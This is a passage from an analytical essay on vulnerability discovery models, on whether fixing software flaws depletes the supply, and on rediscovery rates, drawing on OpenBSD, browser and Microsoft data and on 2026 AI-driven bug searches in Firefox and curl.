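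Under the exponential formula, early data reveal little about the total, $N$, because $N(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$ is almost the same as $N\lambda t$ while $\lambda t$ is small. The data determine the initial discovery rate, $N\lambda$, but many values of $N$ fit almost equally well. A product with 200 vulnerabilities, each with a 10% chance of being found per year, starts with about 20 finds a year. So does a product with 2,000 vulnerabilities and a 1% chance for each. Only the bend in the curve distinguishes the two cases. It appears late, and it can occur because people lose interest in looking as well as because few vulnerabilities remain.

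Ozment's own results are similarly loose. Of seven established reliability models, three passed the tests of accuracy and fit. The most accurate, the logarithmic Poisson model, put the share of vulnerabilities already found at 58.4%. Another put it at 50.5%, and the measure is undefined for the third. The 58.4% is puzzling because the logarithmic Poisson model has no finite total number of vulnerabilities, so the figure is better read as an index of how much the system had improved.

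### Contests on operating systems and browsers

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared five models on the monthly totals for Windows 95 (50 known vulnerabilities), Windows XP (88) and Red Hat Linux 6.2 (118). They judged the fit with a chi-square test, which rejects a curve if it differs from the data by more than chance would explain, and with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra constants and for which lower is better.

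The logistic model was the only one that passed the test on all three systems, and Anderson's model failed on all three. Windows 95 was near the end of its life and its count had levelled off, which none of the other curves could fit. On Red Hat, four models passed easily, and the logistic had the best score. Windows XP was still new and its count was rising almost in a straight line, so the quadratic model had the best score there, 249 against the logistic's 273.

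The fitted totals are more informative than the scores. For Red Hat, the exponential model put the total at about 5,630 vulnerabilities and the logistic model put it at 125, yet both passed the test with p-values above 0.9. For Windows XP, the totals were 5,629 and about 107. For Windows 95, the exponential model failed the test but again gave a total of about 5,630. Three such different systems are very unlikely to have had the same number of vulnerabilities. The fitting program probably started near 5,630 and stayed there because changing the total did not improve the fit.

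Alhazmi and Malaiya were testing their own model. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) ran what they described as the first independent test of such models. They took 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, counted the vulnerabilities in each in up to five ways, and refitted eight models with each additional month of data, producing 32,504 curves. They classed a fit as good if its p-value was at least 0.80 and as a failure if it was below 0.05, and gave half a point for anything in between. They rejected a model if its average score fell below one half.

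Anderson's model and the quadratic model fit badly at every browser age. The others fit adequately in the first year after release. Between one and three years, the S-shaped curves (logistic, Weibull and one based on a folded bell curve) fit best, and after about four years no model fit well enough. Nguyen and Massacci also tested each fitted curve's forecasts against counts from later months. The linear model gave the best forecasts for browsers less than a year old, up to a year ahead, while the logistic model was better for older browsers. No model could forecast 24 months ahead at any age.

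Both studies apply the chi-square test to running totals. The test is meant for independent counts, but each running total includes all the earlier ones, so it is safer to use the p-values to rank the models than to read them as probabilities. The failure of Anderson's model is not enough to show that reliability and security obey different laws, though Nguyen and Massacci take it as the first evidence that they do. The logarithmic Poisson model has the same $k/t$ law with an earlier starting point, and it fit the data for young browsers acceptably. Anderson's law also concerns the amount of testing done, which months since release measure poorly.

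A longer forecast was less accurate. In *Vulnerability Prediction Capability*, Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2019) fitted nine models to counts of vulnerabilities reported in four operating systems and four browsers up to the end of 2015, then compared the forecasts with the running totals from 2016 to 2018. Three models were within 2% on average for Cisco's network operating system. But for Linux, seven of the eight models that had passed the fit test were 24–28% too low, and for Chrome, all five that had passed were 28–32% too low.

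These errors are larger than they look, because most of each running total was already known when the forecast began. Linux had 3,184 reports by the end of 2015 and 5,812 three years later. If the new reports arrived at a steady pace, a forecast of no new reports would have been too low by an average of 27% for Linux and 20% for Chrome. The Chrome models generally did worse than that, but the best Chrome forecast among the nine was only 8% off. It came from the quadratic model, which had failed the fit test on the earlier data.

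Movahedi and colleagues also trained a neural network, which was more accurate than the best acceptable model on all eight products and was within about 4% for Linux and Chrome. It predicts one 30-day step at a time from recent totals. They don't make clear whether those were the actual totals during the test years or the network's own forecasts. Predicting from the actual totals would have been much easier.

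### Counting effort instead of months

The models need a measure of how hard people have searched a product, but calendar time only measures how long it has been available. For ordinary bugs, hours of use are a reasonable substitute, since users come across bugs while doing other things. Attackers look for vulnerabilities on purpose, and Movahedi and colleagues point out that the attackers' effort is very hard to estimate.

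Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a version of their model that measures effort instead of months, using the number of computers running the system, added up over time. They report a very good fit but warn that the data are hard to collect. *E-WBM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) combines an effort measure with the Weibull curve and applies it to eight operating systems. Both effort measures are proxies that rise and fall with interest in the product, because nobody records the hours that strangers spend looking for vulnerabilities.

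In a penetration test, somebody can record them. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for training, in eight sessions of about five hours. They used an automated scanner (ZAP), a tool for intercepting and altering web requests (Burp Suite) and manual inspection, and found 43 vulnerabilities. In their model, a vulnerability that has survived so far also survives session $i$ with probability

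$$(1 - h_i)^{\exp(\beta_1 z_i + \beta_2 b_i + \beta_3 m_i)},$$

where $h_i$ is a baseline chance of discovery and $z_i$, $b_i$ and $m_i$ are the times spent on the three activities. A positive $\beta$ means that more time on that activity makes discovery more likely. The model also has a constant $\omega$ for the number of vulnerabilities that unlimited testing would find.

Sorrentino and colleagues fitted the model to the first seven sessions and forecast the running total after the eighth. The best of eight versions was off by 0.3 vulnerabilities. The logistic model was off by 2.4, or by 1.3 when time was measured as recorded activity time. This result is promising, but the best version has six constants, which is a lot for seven sessions, and the comparison uses only one forecast. Another of the eight versions did worse than the logistic model. Juice Shop comes with its own list of challenges,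 but the study gives no estimate of $\omega$ to compare with it.

The way they measured time is a bigger problem. The recorded activity adds up to about 43 minutes out of some 40 hours, because they recorded only how long it took to reach each vulnerability they found. For manual inspection, they timed themselves retracing the path to a vulnerability they already knew about. They would therefore have recorded almost no effort for a session in which the testers searched hard and found nothing. Those unsuccessful hours are the ones that matter for judging a clean result. Future tests could fix this fairly easily by logging all the time spent on each activity.

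### What goes into the counts

Even an analyst who knew the right formula would be fitting it to reports, which depend on more than the number of vulnerabilities. Popular products attract more searchers, since a find in a widely installed system earns more money or credit. When a product loses its users, reports dwindle even if many vulnerabilities remain. Nguyen and Massacci note that people had stopped looking for vulnerabilities in Firefox 2.0 and found new ones only through research on later versions. In the logistic model, reports level off because few vulnerabilities are left to find, but an observed levelling-off may instead reflect a decline in searching. For the eight products that Movahedi and colleagues studied, the rate of reports peaked after 2015, in some cases two decades after the first report.

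The results also depend on how vulnerabilities are counted. Nguyen and Massacci describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that appears as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the NVD. Ozment's OpenBSD count is 68 if vulnerabilities that were found or fixed together count as one, and 79 if each counts separately. Three of the seven models passed on the count of 68, and none passed on the 79. The models assume that finds are independent, so this result is expected if finding one vulnerability often leads the same person to similar ones nearby. Ozment later argued in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2007) that most work in the field ignores the independence assumption, and pointed out that the public databases record when a vulnerability was reported, which may be long after it was found.

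The code also changes while people search it. Nguyen and Massacci found that each version of Firefox may differ from the one before in 30% or more of its code. Analysts who pool all versions get enough data for a smooth curve, but new code keeps adding vulnerabilities, so the curve has no fixed total to approach. Those who separate the versions have to know which ones each vulnerability affects, and the NVD's lists of affected versions are unreliable. *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) reports several errors in the entries for Chrome, which the researchers checked because nearly all of its vulnerabilities seemed to go back to its first versions. Some newer models describe successive releases jointly. An early model of this type, a weighted sum of logistic curves, fitted two versions each of Apache and MySQL hardly any better than a single logistic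 curve did.

### What the models are still useful for

A fitted curve can still predict next quarter's workload. A vendor that has to fix whatever people report needs to know roughly how many reports to expect, not why people make them. Ozment lists uses for such predictions, including allocating developers' time, scheduling patches and telling customers how often they will have to install them. The browser results suggest using a straight line for the first year and a logistic curve for the next two, and forecasting no more than a year ahead. Such an analysis supports, at most, a statement about how many vulnerabilities "will be reported in the NVD", as Movahedi and colleagues put it, for a product over some period.

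Comparing the security of rival products is more doubtful. Ozment suggested it in 2005 but by 2007 called the suggestion premature, because two products may differ in how many people search them for vulnerabilities as well as in how many vulnerabilities they have.

Estimating the initial number of flaws requires information from outside the curve. Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest multiplying a program's size by the density of known vulnerabilities in similar programs. Windows 95 had 0.0033 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which would give 132 for the 40 million lines of Windows XP. Alhazmi and Malaiya report that limits of this kind make forecasts noticeably better, but the density counts only vulnerabilities that people have found, so it is probably too low. An analyst can also fit several models and use the full range of their estimates. For OpenBSD, the estimates range from 76 to 201,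 which changes Bishop and Bloomfield's guaranteed failure rate by a factor of 2.6. For Red Hat, they range from 125 to 5,630, which changes the rate by a factor of 45, so the fitted curves are of no real help.

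## Whether fixing vulnerabilities depletes the supply

Each successful repair leaves a program with one fewer vulnerability. If the program started with 50, testers should notice after a few years of repairs that new ones have become scarce, but if it started with 50,000, they would notice no change. Security researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about which case is closer to the truth. The answer affects how to interpret a test that finds nothing. That result is about what one would expect if repairs have nearly exhausted the supply, but it more likely reflects a short or unlucky search if the supply is as large as ever.

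### Should the finder report it?

Rescorla opened the dispute in 2004 by asking whether people who find vulnerabilities do any good by reporting them. A report normally leads to a patch, but it also tells attackers about a flaw they may not have known, and many users install patches months late. Let $C_{pub}$ be the damage from break-ins after a vulnerability becomes public, and $C_{priv}$ the damage that attackers do before that, if they find it themselves and keep it quiet. A finder who reports the vulnerability brings about $C_{pub}$. If the finder stays silent, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which happens with probability $p_r$. The attacker's break-ins eventually give the flaw away, so the damage is then $C_{priv} + C_{pub}$. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

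$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If secret break-ins do a quarter as much damage as public ones, $p_r$ has to be above 80% for the rule to favor disclosure. The rule overstates the case for disclosure in one respect, because it assumes that anyone who rediscovers the vulnerability is an attacker.

The size of the supply matters because it limits $p_r$, the chance that somebody will find a particular vulnerability again. If people find vulnerabilities in random order, as Rescorla assumes, that chance is at most the share of the program's vulnerabilities that people find during its lifetime. The limit is 80% if they find 80 out of 100, but 0.8% if they find 80 out of 10,000. With a very large supply, reporting a flaw does more harm than good, because attackers would almost never have found it and have thousands of others to look for.

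Slow depletion doesn't justify reporting vulnerabilities either. Even if somebody would eventually find every vulnerability, leaving one unreported delays the damage. Rescorla calculated that, at discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cost 12% to 52% more than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile.

### Eight groups of vulnerabilities, one clear decline

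Rescorla tested whether supplies were shrinking using the May 2003 version of ICAT, the US government database that later became the NVD. To keep new code from affecting the results, Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities found each quarter within fixed groups. Each group contained either the vulnerabilities in one version of a program or those that first appeared in any of the programs in a given year. The table shows the quarter-to-quarter change in the number found, estimated from the best-fitting straight line, with p-values for that line and for an exponential decline.

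| Group | Change per quarter | p-value, straight line | p-value, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | +0.06 | 0.59 | No fit |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | −0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | −0.63 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Introduced in 1997 | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Introduced in 1998 | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Introduced in 1999 | −1.25 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
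| Introduced in 2000 | −1.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a trend. Only the 1999 group met that threshold. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant finding rate and gave only very weak support for depletion.

This is much weaker than showing that the rate is constant. Seven of the eight slopes are negative. The best-fitting exponentials halve the finding rate every 1.7 years for Red Hat and every 2.1 years for FreeBSD. That would be rapid depletion, but the estimates are unreliable because Red Hat had only 51 vulnerabilities and FreeBSD 39. Two standard errors either side of the Red Hat slope range from a loss of 1.5 finds per quarter, every quarter, to a gain of 0.2. Samples this small could easily hide a real decline. Fisher's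 method, which pools several independent tests into one, gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the four programs when testing only for a decline, so Rescorla's own figures are borderline.

Rescorla points out that other features of the data exaggerate depletion. A program released in 2000 could not have a four-year-old vulnerability by 2003, so old vulnerabilities look rarer than they are. When Rescorla ignored this effect and fitted one exponential curve to all 1,391 vulnerabilities, the fitted constant implied a half-life of 2.8 years. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another.) Rescorla treats the fitted rate as the fastest depletion the data could support. Restricting the analysis to high-severity vulnerabilities made the rate slightly slower.

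The study also has no measure of how hard people searched. Rescorla notes that the only available indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was the quantity under study. He therefore suggests moving only some effort from routine bug-hunting to faster patching and recovery, and he exempts research into new classes of vulnerability.

### The old code in OpenBSD

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment criticized the ICAT data. People who report a vulnerability often test only the newest version, so ICAT can make an old flaw look newer than it is. Its publication dates could be months late, and it left out many vulnerabilities from before September 1999. Ozment instead traced each OpenBSD vulnerability back through the source code to the version that introduced it. Two models fitted the resulting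 counts acceptably and indicated depletion, though Ozment warned that other models might fit as well without indicating depletion.

Ozment withdrew part of this in a note on the first page of the current version. A larger data set had shown that depletion began later in OpenBSD's life and was slower than the paper had estimated. Ozment still held that reports about the old code were declining, but told readers to use the newer analysis.

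*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked OpenBSD through fifteen versions over 7.5 years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. At the end of that period, 61% of the lines of code were unchanged since version 2.3, and 87 of the 140 reported vulnerabilities (62%) had already been present in that version. The old code therefore had roughly its proportional share of the vulnerabilities.

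Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. If the rate had been constant, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 times. A separate trend test showed a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. But the decline was slow. Half of the reported foundational vulnerabilities survived at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3, and the median for all foundational vulnerabilities must be longer because some were still undiscovered.

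Of seven reliability models, only the logarithmic Poisson model, in which the rate follows a $k/t$ law, passed the tests of fit and prediction. Its expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day in 1998 to 0.024 a day in late 2005. Under this law, each halving takes longer than the last. The first took about seven years, and the next would take about 14 years from 2005, with some 86 more foundational vulnerabilities found in that time. Ozment and Schechter also report that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities, but this figure is only an index of improvement, like the 58.4% in Ozment's earlier study.

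This is much better evidence than Rescorla had, and it establishes that reports declined. It is less certain that depletion was the cause, because Ozment and Schechter could not adjust for the number or skill of the people searching, and interest in seven-year-old code may have faded. They also chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, reasoning that if even this system showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. That choice makes it harder to generalize the decline they found to ordinary software.

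### Old flaws run down while new ones arrive

Users are exposed to vulnerabilities in new code as well as old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted all security fixes, whatever the age of the code, in Mozilla's products and two server programs, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat. If vulnerabilities were getting scarcer and harder to fix, the fix rate should have dropped. It stayed roughly level for httpd from 2007 and rose for Tomcat. Mozilla's rate fell by 93%, from about 1.4 fixes a day to under 0.1, but Neuhaus and Plattner attribute this to the developers' move to a code repository that the study did not cover.

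The researchers found no evidence of diminishing returns, but their measure is rough. They counted uploads of repaired code, and a single Mozilla advisory needed 85 of them. Nearly every Tomcat fix took two, because developers repaired two versions separately. They could not link 68 of Tomcat's 89 vulnerabilities to any fix. A steady rate of fixes may also reflect how many people were available to do the work.

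Ozment and Schechter found that the rate at which people reported foundational vulnerabilities declined. Neuhaus and Plattner remark that such vulnerabilities can, by definition, only become fewer, but that is true of the number remaining, not of the reporting rate. If the supply had been large enough, the rate could have stayed level for decades, so the decline was not inevitable.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. They used an algorithm to trace the lines that each patch changed back to the release that introduced them. In both products, vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release, but in newly written code the rate rose and fell without a trend. They conclude that both products became more secure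 with time, although the developers did not necessarily write safer code.

The first half of that conclusion needs more caution than the second. Shi and colleagues could count a vulnerability only if somebody found it by 2020, which left little time to find those in recent releases. Suppose a product always contains 1,000 vulnerabilities, each with about a 10% chance of discovery per year, and developers add new ones as fast as people find the existing ones. A nine-year study would count 593 vulnerabilities in the first release but only 95 in a release from the start of the ninth year. This apparent fall of 84% would come entirely from the study's end date. Shi and colleagues mention that their figures for the last few releases may be too low, but half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than 16 months and a tenth lasted more than seven years, so the undercount also affects much earlier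 releases. It matters less for the 22 years of OpenBSD releases than for the nine years of Firefox releases.

### A pool that new code refills

The findings from old code and from whole products fit together once new vulnerabilities enter the calculation. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) writes the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a system, $U$, as a pool that changes at the rate

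$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the rate at which new code and configuration changes introduce vulnerabilities, $d$ is the rate at which people discover them, and $\chi$ is the rate at which they disappear undiscovered, for example because developers delete the code. The discovery rate is proportional to the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, $U$, so $d = \lambda U$. If $\eta$ is zero, $U$ eventually falls to zero. Otherwise, ignoring $\chi$, it settles at $\eta/\lambda$.

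At that level, people discover $\lambda \times \eta/\lambda = \eta$ vulnerabilities a year. In the long run, the number found each year therefore depends only on how fast developers introduce vulnerabilities. Better searching shrinks the pool. Suppose developers add 50 vulnerabilities a year to a product and each has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, so the pool holds 500. Then a new technique makes each vulnerability ten times easier to find.

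| Year | Found during the year | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new technique | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 334 | 216 |
| 2 | 155 | 111 |
| 3 | 88 | 72 |
| 4 | 64 | 58 |
| 5 | 55 | 53 |

About as many vulnerabilities are found in year 5 as before the new technique, although the pool has shrunk by about nine-tenths. A level discovery rate, like the one for httpd, is therefore compatible with a small pool, a large one, or one that has recently shrunk sharply. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by holding the code fixed, which sets $\eta$ to zero.

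The example gives every vulnerability the same hit rate. In practice, testers see widely varying hit rates, which would make the surge fade much more slowly, because a tenfold improvement also makes it feasible to find many flaws that nobody could realistically have found before. Faghani focuses on what happens after discovery. In a simulation of 260 connected systems, faster discovery left a growing backlog of known but unrepaired vulnerabilities. Depleting the supply requires fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them, and the people who fix them may not be able to keep up. The simulation uses invented parameters, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it in any real product.

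### Dense or sparse?

Dan Geer, a security analyst, asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces the number available to attackers, but if they are dense, one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security". Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, applied this distinction to the debate over whether intelligence agencies should report the vulnerabilities they find or keep them for their own use. If vulnerabilities are dense, an agency that keeps one gives up little security, since a rival would probably find different ones. If they are sparse, the rival may well find the same one.

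Whether a supply of vulnerabilities is dense or sparse depends on who is searching. For Paddy, the part-time attacker in Anderson's example, a million bugs were a dense supply and a thousand were a sparse one. The same supply can be sparse for a novice, who would find only the few easy flaws, and dense for an expert with the source code.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) say they have resolved the debate with a mathematical proof. They wrote a 622-line C program, the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with 11 functions that each contain a classic flaw. Each time it runs, the program reads a counter $n$, writes a module containing five more flaws, compiles it as a separate library and adds one to the counter. The details of each flaw depend on $n$. For example, one buffer in module 7 holds 23 bytes and the corresponding buffer in module 42 holds 58, so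 an attacker needs a different exploit for each.

After $k$ runs there are $11 + 5k$ vulnerabilities. This exceeds any number $C$ once $k$ is greater than $(C - 11)/5$, so there is no upper limit. Each module is a separate component that someone can repair without changing the rest, as the rules for CVE identifiers (the standard public labels for vulnerabilities) require for separate entries. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos conclude that this program, and therefore software as a whole, has infinitely many vulnerabilities.

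The paper answers the objection that the program makes its flaws on purpose by arguing that the number of vulnerabilities doesn't depend on how they arose. The real C program would stop at around 10.7 billion vulnerabilities, when its counter reached its maximum value, but the proof concerns an idealised computer without that limit. Another objection is that all the modules share a few underlying mistakes, to which the paper replies that separate components normally get separate identifiers. This objection has more force in practice than under the counting rules, because an owner who corrected the generator's five templates would prevent every future vulnerability of these kinds with one small edit.

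The proof is sound for a program that keeps writing new flawed code. In Faghani's equation, the Factory has an $\eta$ of five per run indefinitely. But Rescorla and the OpenBSD researchers disagreed about code that stays the same apart from repairs. Such code has a finite number of lines, and if each vulnerability must be separately repairable, it also has a finite number of vulnerabilities. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that their result doesn't give any individual piece of ordinary software infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a well-engineered program. Their proof therefore doesn't help settle whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse.

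Whether the number of flaws is finite doesn't settle whether fixing them depletes the supply in practice. A million hard-to-find flaws are inexhaustible for practical purposes, while the failure rate, which is what matters to a user, can fall even if the number of flaws is infinite. If the $k/\lambda$ spread of hit rates continues down to zero, the total is infinite, but the failure rate still falls as $k/t$. Nearly all the remaining flaws are so hard to hit that nobody will ever find them.

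### What AI searches have found in Firefox

In 2026, AI models suddenly made searching far cheaper, which provided a new way to test whether fixing vulnerabilities depletes the supply. Firefox is a good test case because Mozilla, its maker, had already spent years fuzzing it, auditing it and paying outsiders for vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, by Bobby Holley, describes two searches with models from the AI company Anthropic. The first, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The second, with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in Firefox 150.

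In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities altogether, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*. Of the 271 from the Mythos search, 180 were high severity, meaning a user could fall victim just by visiting a malicious page. The software around the model made it write and run a test case to confirm each suspected flaw, so the count is not inflated by false reports, which earlier AI tools produced in large numbers.

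One of the vulnerabilities was a 20-year-old memory error in the component that transforms XML documents. It must have been in the browser during all nine years that Shi and colleagues studied, but their counts missed it because nobody had found it yet. Their counts also missed any of the other 270 vulnerabilities that date from before 2020. The apparent decline in Firefox's vulnerability density was therefore at least partly a decline in what searchers could find at the time.

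Holley nevertheless concludes that the number of defects is finite and that defenders will soon be able to find every one. One reason is that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. Another is that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that stronger models won't uncover a further layer of flaws. Holley's explanation is that people build browsers in modules simple enough for a human to reason about. In a footnote, Holley warns that code may outgrow human comprehension as AI writes more of it.

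These observations are about kinds of vulnerability, so they don't show whether the number of vulnerabilities is running down. A model that can find every kind may still have only a small chance of finding a particular vulnerability in a single run. Developers also keep adding code, so Mozilla would have to go on finding each new flaw before attackers do. Mozilla plans to have the AI tools scan code changes as developers submit them, which would help by lowering $\eta$.

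Security Boulevard reports a different objection from Davi Ottenheimer, the president of a security consultancy. He said Mozilla had not shown what Mythos could find that cheaper models or existing tools could not. Ottenheimer ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models in a custom harness and reported finding eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of them matched Mythos finds. If that holds up on a larger scale, much of the April surge came from systematic searching that any competent model could have done. It would also mean that attackers can afford the same search, so a vulnerability that is easy for these tools to find is dangerous until Mozilla fixes it.

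If the supply is running down, the counts should fall after the first surge, towards the rate at which new code adds vulnerabilities. The autumn figures don't show this yet. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of high severity, according to the Japanese trade site Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That single release fixed nearly eight times the 2025 monthly average. In early November, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Cyber had identified another 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes's *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

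Mozilla changed how it counts vulnerabilities and how often it releases Firefox, which makes a trend hard to read from these numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under a single CVE identifier and now publishes a separate advisory for each. CVE counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. April's figure of 423 is a better match for the new CVE counts because it counted bugs, but it covers a month, while the new counts cover a single release, and Firefox has released new versions more often since September. The drop from 423 in a month to 167 in a release could be due to depletion or just to a shorter interval.

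The 81 finds are also ambiguous because the flaws may have come in with code added after Firefox 150, in which case they are not evidence of how thorough the Mythos search was. If they were already in Firefox 150, that search missed them, and the supply was larger than the April count suggested. Tracing each flaw to the version that introduced it, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would distinguish the two cases.

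### Two empty lists and then 29 reports

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is far smaller than Firefox and runs on billions of devices. Its record in 2026 is more revealing because several AI systems searched it in turn. On 11 May its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that Mythos had found only one confirmed vulnerability in the program, which people had been auditing for years. The announcement set off a wave of further searching, and by late June curl had published a release with 18 CVEs, its most ever, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

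The supply of curl vulnerabilities seemed to be running out on 24 August, when Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Mythos could find nothing more, and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and by the next day had submitted 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), the source for this account, is AISLE's own publicity, but it reproduces Stenberg's public posts from both days. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg also credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

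Mythos had found one vulnerability in May and reported none in August, so to someone using only Mythos, the supply would have looked depleted. But there were evidently still vulnerabilities for AISLE to find. The two clean results, like those from a fuzzer that has stopped finding anything, were poor evidence of what a different tool would find.

In late October, curl was still receiving about ten reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the maintainers saw "no end" to the reports and did not expect them to slow for several months. The maintainers were so overloaded that on 26 October they began handling all but the serious reports in public, so that others could help.

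Most of the reports concern minor flaws. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating 44 low and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). For several years, more than 90% of all submissions to curl have turned out to be below high severity. The supply of serious vulnerabilities may therefore be shrinking while the total count rises, especially if easier searching leads people to report flaws that would not have been worth an expert's time before. Rescorla's data showed no sign that severe vulnerabilities run out faster than others, but they came from a period when finding each vulnerability took human labour.

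Stenberg also says that if curl had not asked Anthropic for the scan, somebody else with a capable model would probably have found the same 45 flaws. Rescorla's case against disclosure, however, assumed that two searchers rarely find the same vulnerability. When many people run similar tools on the same code, $p_r$ can be high even if the total supply of vulnerabilities is very large. Reporting a vulnerability then does some good, because an attacker was likely to find it too.

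## How often different searchers find the same vulnerability

AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl just after two other AI systems had reported none. How unusual this is depends on how much different searchers' findings usually overlap. Suppose two teams test the same program separately, and one finds 20 vulnerabilities and the other 15. If 12 are the same, each team found most of what the other found, and a third team would probably add little. If only two are the same, each team missed nearly everything the other found, and a third would probably find mostly new ones. When overlap is that low, the fact that one team found nothing is poor evidence about what the next team would find.

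### Counting second reports

Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare against Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft sometimes thanked more than one person for reporting a flaw. Microsoft credited somebody for 182 vulnerabilities. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, Ozment could confirm from published write-ups or by email that two or three people had found the flaw independently.

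A second find could count only if it reached Microsoft before the patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw afterwards. Ozment estimated that Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch and only rarely more than seven. But of the 14 flaws with more than one finder, seven took longer than three months and three took more than a year. One would expect this if the chance of a second find grows the longer a flaw stays unpatched. The 7.7% therefore depends on both how fast Microsoft produced patches and how people searched.

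Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the same approach on 2,679 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. For 340 of them (12.7%), at least two parties had reported the flaw before it became public. The vendor could be one of those parties, so a flaw that Google's own fuzzers found and an outsider also reported would count.

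The 12.7% is a corrected figure. The first version of the study, published in July 2017, relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database, but some of those duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The study still misses some rediscoveries. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one, so the study doesn't count it as a rediscovery.

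Vulnerabilities that people keep secret are harder to study. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare data about them, which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained. The data covered 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart looked up which of the underlying flaws had since become public. They treated the collection as a stockpile that its owner checks at regular intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated what share of the stock had become public and removed those exploits before starting the next interval. The median share was 5.76% for intervals of a year and 0.87% for intervals of 90 days.

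Over the whole 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public. The group disclosed eight of these itself, for example as teaching material, so outsiders found about 36% of the total.

| Vulnerabilities | Who counted as a second finder | Time allowed | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Another outsider who told Microsoft | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| 1,798 in Chrome, 2009–2017 | Any other party, including Google | Until the patch | 10.8% |
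| 472 in Firefox, 2012–2016 | Any other party, including Mozilla | Until the patch | 14.0% |
| 352 in Android, 2015–2016 | Any other party, including Google | Until the patch | 21.9% |
| 57 in OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | Another credited party | Until the patch | 3.5% |
| 207 private exploits, 2002–2016 | Anyone who made the flaw public | 90 days | 0.9% (median) |
| The same | The same | One year | 5.8% (median) |
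| The same | The same | Up to 14 years | 36% |

### Why the rates differ

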